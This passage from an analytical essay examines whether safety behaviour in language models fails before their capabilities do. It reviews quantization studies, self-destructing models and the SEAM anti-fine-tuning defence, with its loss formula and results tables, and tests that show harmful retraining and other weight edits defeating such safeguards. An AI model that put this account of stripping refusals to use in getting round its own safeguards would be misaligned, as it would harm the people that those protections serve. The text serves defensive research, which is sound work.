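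*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested nine models by compressing the working memory in which a model holds the conversation. Refusals collapsed once the compression passed a threshold, which ranged from 6 bits to 2 depending on the model. In a Qwen model at 6 bits, the score for following instructions also fell, from 69.5 to 16.8 per cent. That model's refusals and its ability to follow instructions therefore failed at about the same level of compression, with no margin between them.

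A larger Qwen model behaved differently in *QuantiBias* (2026). It still refused 98 per cent of directly harmful requests at 1.13 bits per weight, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 95.2 to 87.7 per cent. Refusal outlasted some of the model's ability, but the model had probably kept most of its dangerous abilities, so the result doesn't show whether those or refusal would fail first. Bias in the model's open-ended writing increased before its ability changed at all, so different safeguards can fail at different points in the same model.

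The direction in which compression changes a model's safety behaviour also seems unpredictable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared three small models before and after compression. On harmless prompts worded like attacks, one compressed model refused 5.7 percentage points more often than before and another 8.6 points less often. The changes in safety behaviour did not track the number of bits or the loss of ability. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that following instructions, refusing harmful requests and resisting deceptive prompts degrade independently.

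Pruning, which removes weights altogether, can produce the wanted result if someone chooses the weights carefully. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), selective pruning made unsafe answers less likely and refusals more likely, while the model's comprehension held up. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that protects the parts of a model that matter for refusal. It achieved refusal rates up to 50 per cent higher than ordinary pruning with the same amount of computation. Both results depend on deliberate selection, which is absent when the damage is accidental.

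Random faults are even less orderly. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in a small language model, at a rate of about 3 in 10,000, in 500 trials. The model broke down in 26 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. In some of the breakdowns, one flipped bit was enough to reproduce the damage. The same fault rate can therefore ruin the model or barely affect it, depending on which bits flip.

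That experiment measured only how well the model predicted text, so it can't show whether refusals would have failed first. If safeguards occupy a small fraction of the weights, most random faults will land elsewhere. But the model's abilities still might not fail first, because a large model can keep a skill after losing many weights, and the safeguard may depend on only a few.

### From blocked tasks to self-destruction

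Researchers have tried to train models to fail in the right order, at least when someone retrains them for harmful purposes. They are mainly concerned about models with published weights, which anyone can download and retrain.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the idea. Their method starts from a working model and repeats three steps:

1. Retrain a copy of the model briefly on a harmful task, as a malicious user might.
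2. Measure how well the copy performs that task.
3. Adjust the original so that such a copy would do worse, while keeping the original good at a permitted task.

"Self-Destructing Models" reports a test of this approach on a very small language model that read professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying each person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. Even after a search through 50 retraining settings, the protected model learned the blocked task no better than a model that started with random weights, but it still learned professions well. Simulating 16 steps of retraining while building the protection was enough, although the simulated attackers in the test used up to 1,000.

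This method blocks a chosen task and leaves the model's other abilities intact, so it does not cause the general collapse that later researchers wanted. Henderson and colleagues aimed to make harmful retraining require so many resources that a malicious user would rather start from scratch. They warned that people might trust the mechanism too much.

### How SEAM sets its trap

SEAM, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper, is designed to make harmful retraining ruin the model's general ability. It works on gradients, the directions in which small changes to the weights would increase the model's error on some data fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

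Let g(harm) be the gradient for harmful answers and g(ordinary) the gradient for ordinary ones. If someone takes a small training step of size η towards harmful answers, the error on ordinary tasks changes by roughly

−η × |g(harm)| × |g(ordinary)| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. When they point in similar directions, cos θ is positive and the step also reduces the ordinary error. When they point in opposing directions, cos θ is negative, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

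SEAM's training minimises the sum

L = L(unlearn) + α × L(refuse) + β × cos θ

The last term pushes the gradients apart so that harmful retraining damages the model. L(unlearn) raises the error on harmful answers, so harmful retraining takes more steps and does more damage. L(refuse) trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and without it the model's ability collapsed before any attack. The usual settings were α = 1 and β = 0.01.

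Wang and colleagues mainly tested Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, along with four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion. They compared SEAM with earlier defences, including RMU, TAR, Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine and RepNoise. Under strong harmful retraining, models protected by most of the earlier defences became much more harmful and kept their general ability. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the average test score only slightly, from 51.6 per cent for the unprotected model to 50.8 per cent.

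The next table shows averages over 20 repetitions at five strengths of harmful retraining. Ability is the average score on four general tests, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Strength of retraining | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
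| 3 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the two highest strengths, the protected model produced strings of disconnected short words. On average, it was not both harmful and capable at any strength, which is the order of failure a weak link should provide.

Three related methods aim to make harmful retraining damage the model in different ways. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates one step of harmful retraining and trains the model so that, after such a step, it tends to answer everything with a fixed word, such as "error". Chen and colleagues train a model to answer harmful questions with well-written but irrelevant replies, such as instructions for making coffee. Harmful retraining then has to make well-written replies less likely, which should damage the model's answers in general. *Token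 Buncher* (2025) deals with harmful reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of showing it examples. It adds a source of noise that makes the model collapse.

### Necessity and permanence

Self-destructive models meet the passive-failure condition better than most software. The training step that teaches the harmful answer also damages the model, so no detector has to recognise an attack and no command has to trigger the damage.

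It is harder to show that the lost ability is necessary for causing harm. Writing a dangerous plan takes a good command of language, so a model that can only produce fragments can't do it. But someone whose copy collapses can download an unprotected model of similar ability, much like replacing a failed weak-link capacitor with a spare. Henderson and colleagues made the same objection to restricting access to models. Some harms also need little general ability, as in the case of the misused credentials. In a warning system, a collapsed model could itself be dangerous, because a random output might be a false alarm.

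The damage seems to last. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model with 10,000 further examples and about 50 times the computation of the original attack, but its ability rose from 24.5 per cent to at most 25.8, compared with 51.6 before the attack. However, the failure is permanent only for that copy of the model. Anyone who kept the downloaded file can start again with an intact copy, just as destroying a key is ineffective if another copy survives.

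### A measured order and a derived one

Engineers can use physics to derive the order in which a capacitor and the steel switch beside it will fail, then check that order with tests. The evidence for SEAM's order of failure, however, comes almost entirely from tests.

The gradient formula is a kind of derivation, but it holds only for a small step from the published weights. After that step, both gradients have changed and are no longer guaranteed to be opposed. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in a shortcut they use to compute the training step, but this theorem does not concern the order of failure. Chen and colleagues prove a more relevant result, that harmful retraining can reduce general ability. Their proof treats the model as a simple linear system and establishes that "there exists some parameter settings" with this result. Experiments are still needed to determine whether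 a real model has such settings and whether it would lose its general ability before its safeguards.

A deeper difficulty is that a model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions, whereas temperature can only rise or fall. No known law guarantees that every sequence of changes that turns a safe model into a harmful one will make it collapse first.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 per cent while its ability is above 30 per cent. None of the attacks in their main comparison on Llama 2 met this standard, but three cases elsewhere in the paper did.

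| Case | Harmfulness with SEAM | Ability with SEAM | Harmfulness without SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights | 17.5% | 40.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 12.6% | 35.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama 2, harm of kinds absent from SEAM's training | 11.7% | 49.7% | 27.1% |

SEAM greatly reduced the harm in all three cases, but each model kept a usable share of its ability after its safeguards had begun to fail, so the order of failure was wrong.

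The order of failure also depends on tuning. With β at a hundredth of its usual value, one strong attack left the model with a harmfulness of 67.5 per cent and an ability of 47.3 per cent. Developers can avoid that setting, but they have to find it by experiment and would have to look again for each new model. Wang and colleagues also report that altering the weights by a method other than harmful retraining defeated the protected model's safeguards almost as often as the unprotected model's. A weak link has the same limitation when a crash crushes it instead of heating it.

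The main independent test of durability is less favourable to such methods. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences against harmful retraining and tested six, including CTRAP and SDD, on four models. They continued the retraining well past the point where most evaluations stop. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model, under the strongest retraining, all six protected versions scored within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

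Some defences held up better. One kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one of the four models, although that model had lost about a third of its ability before the attack began. In other runs, harmfulness rose only as ability fell, which was the intended trade-off. But in one run with CTRAP, which is designed to sacrifice ability, the model lost only about an eighth of its ability while harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52.

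Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers build these defences. Each defence relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. Zloczower and colleagues place SEAM in the same classification but did not test it. Wang and colleagues ran six longer attacks on SEAM, and harmfulness stayed below their 10 per cent limit in all six, though it reached 9.7 and 9.9 per cent in two. SEAM may therefore be more durable than its rivals, but outside researchers have yet to confirm this.

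### What a measured order is worth

A defender of self-destructive models can reply that weapon safety relies on measurement too, and that even Sandia only "asserts" that its weapons meet Walske's limits. If SEAM cuts a model's harmfulness from about 80 per cent to almost nothing across a range of attacks, and reduces its ability by less than one percentage point, it will probably stop some people with little skill or patience. Henderson and colleagues aimed only to make misuse harder.

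This is a good reason to add such a method to a model that its developer would publish anyway, but a poor reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, or to treat the model's collapse as the last barrier in a weapon system. Unlike a fire that has melted a weak link, someone with a copy of the weights can start again and try a different attack. The share of attacks that failed in a fixed set of experiments is therefore a poor guide to whether the next one will fail.

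Even for random stresses, the tests have far too few repetitions to establish a guaranteed order of failure. If the parts never fail in the wrong order in 20 repetitions, this shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of wrong-order failures is below about 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million repetitions without a wrong-order failure.

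SEAM also does not respond to the accident that disabled the guard models. It is designed to allow retraining for legitimate purposes, so the trap is meant to stay inactive when the training data are harmless. In one test, after retraining on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the protected model refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests, against 90 per cent for the unprotected model. This is evidence of a sturdier strong link, but if harmless retraining did eventually wear the refusals away, the model would probably still be able to fulfil unsafe requests.

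Better experiments could support a stronger claim. Researchers who did not develop the method would need to increase each stress until the model stopped working, measuring the safeguards and the dangerous ability at every stage. They should report how far apart the two failures were, because a small gap is weak evidence of a dependable order. They should measure the dangerous ability directly, since scores on general tests may fall before or after it does.

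Predictions would be stronger evidence than explanations given after the results. Stevens set the same standard for weapons in a fire. Similarly, So and colleagues fixed 177 predictions before the corresponding tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, and the other 15 held in part or could not be scored. That is a useful record for a young subject, but a weapon designer could not rely on melting-point predictions that were right less than two-thirds of the time.

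To derive the order of failure, engineers would need a proof that no change to the weights below a stated size can make the model both harmful and capable, and evidence that the expected stress cannot cause a larger change. They might be able to limit the change from random hardware faults by detecting and correcting memory errors, but they could not limit the change from retraining, because whoever holds the weights decides how much to change them. The proof would also need an exact definition of a harmful answer, which is much harder to write than a definition of a memory error.
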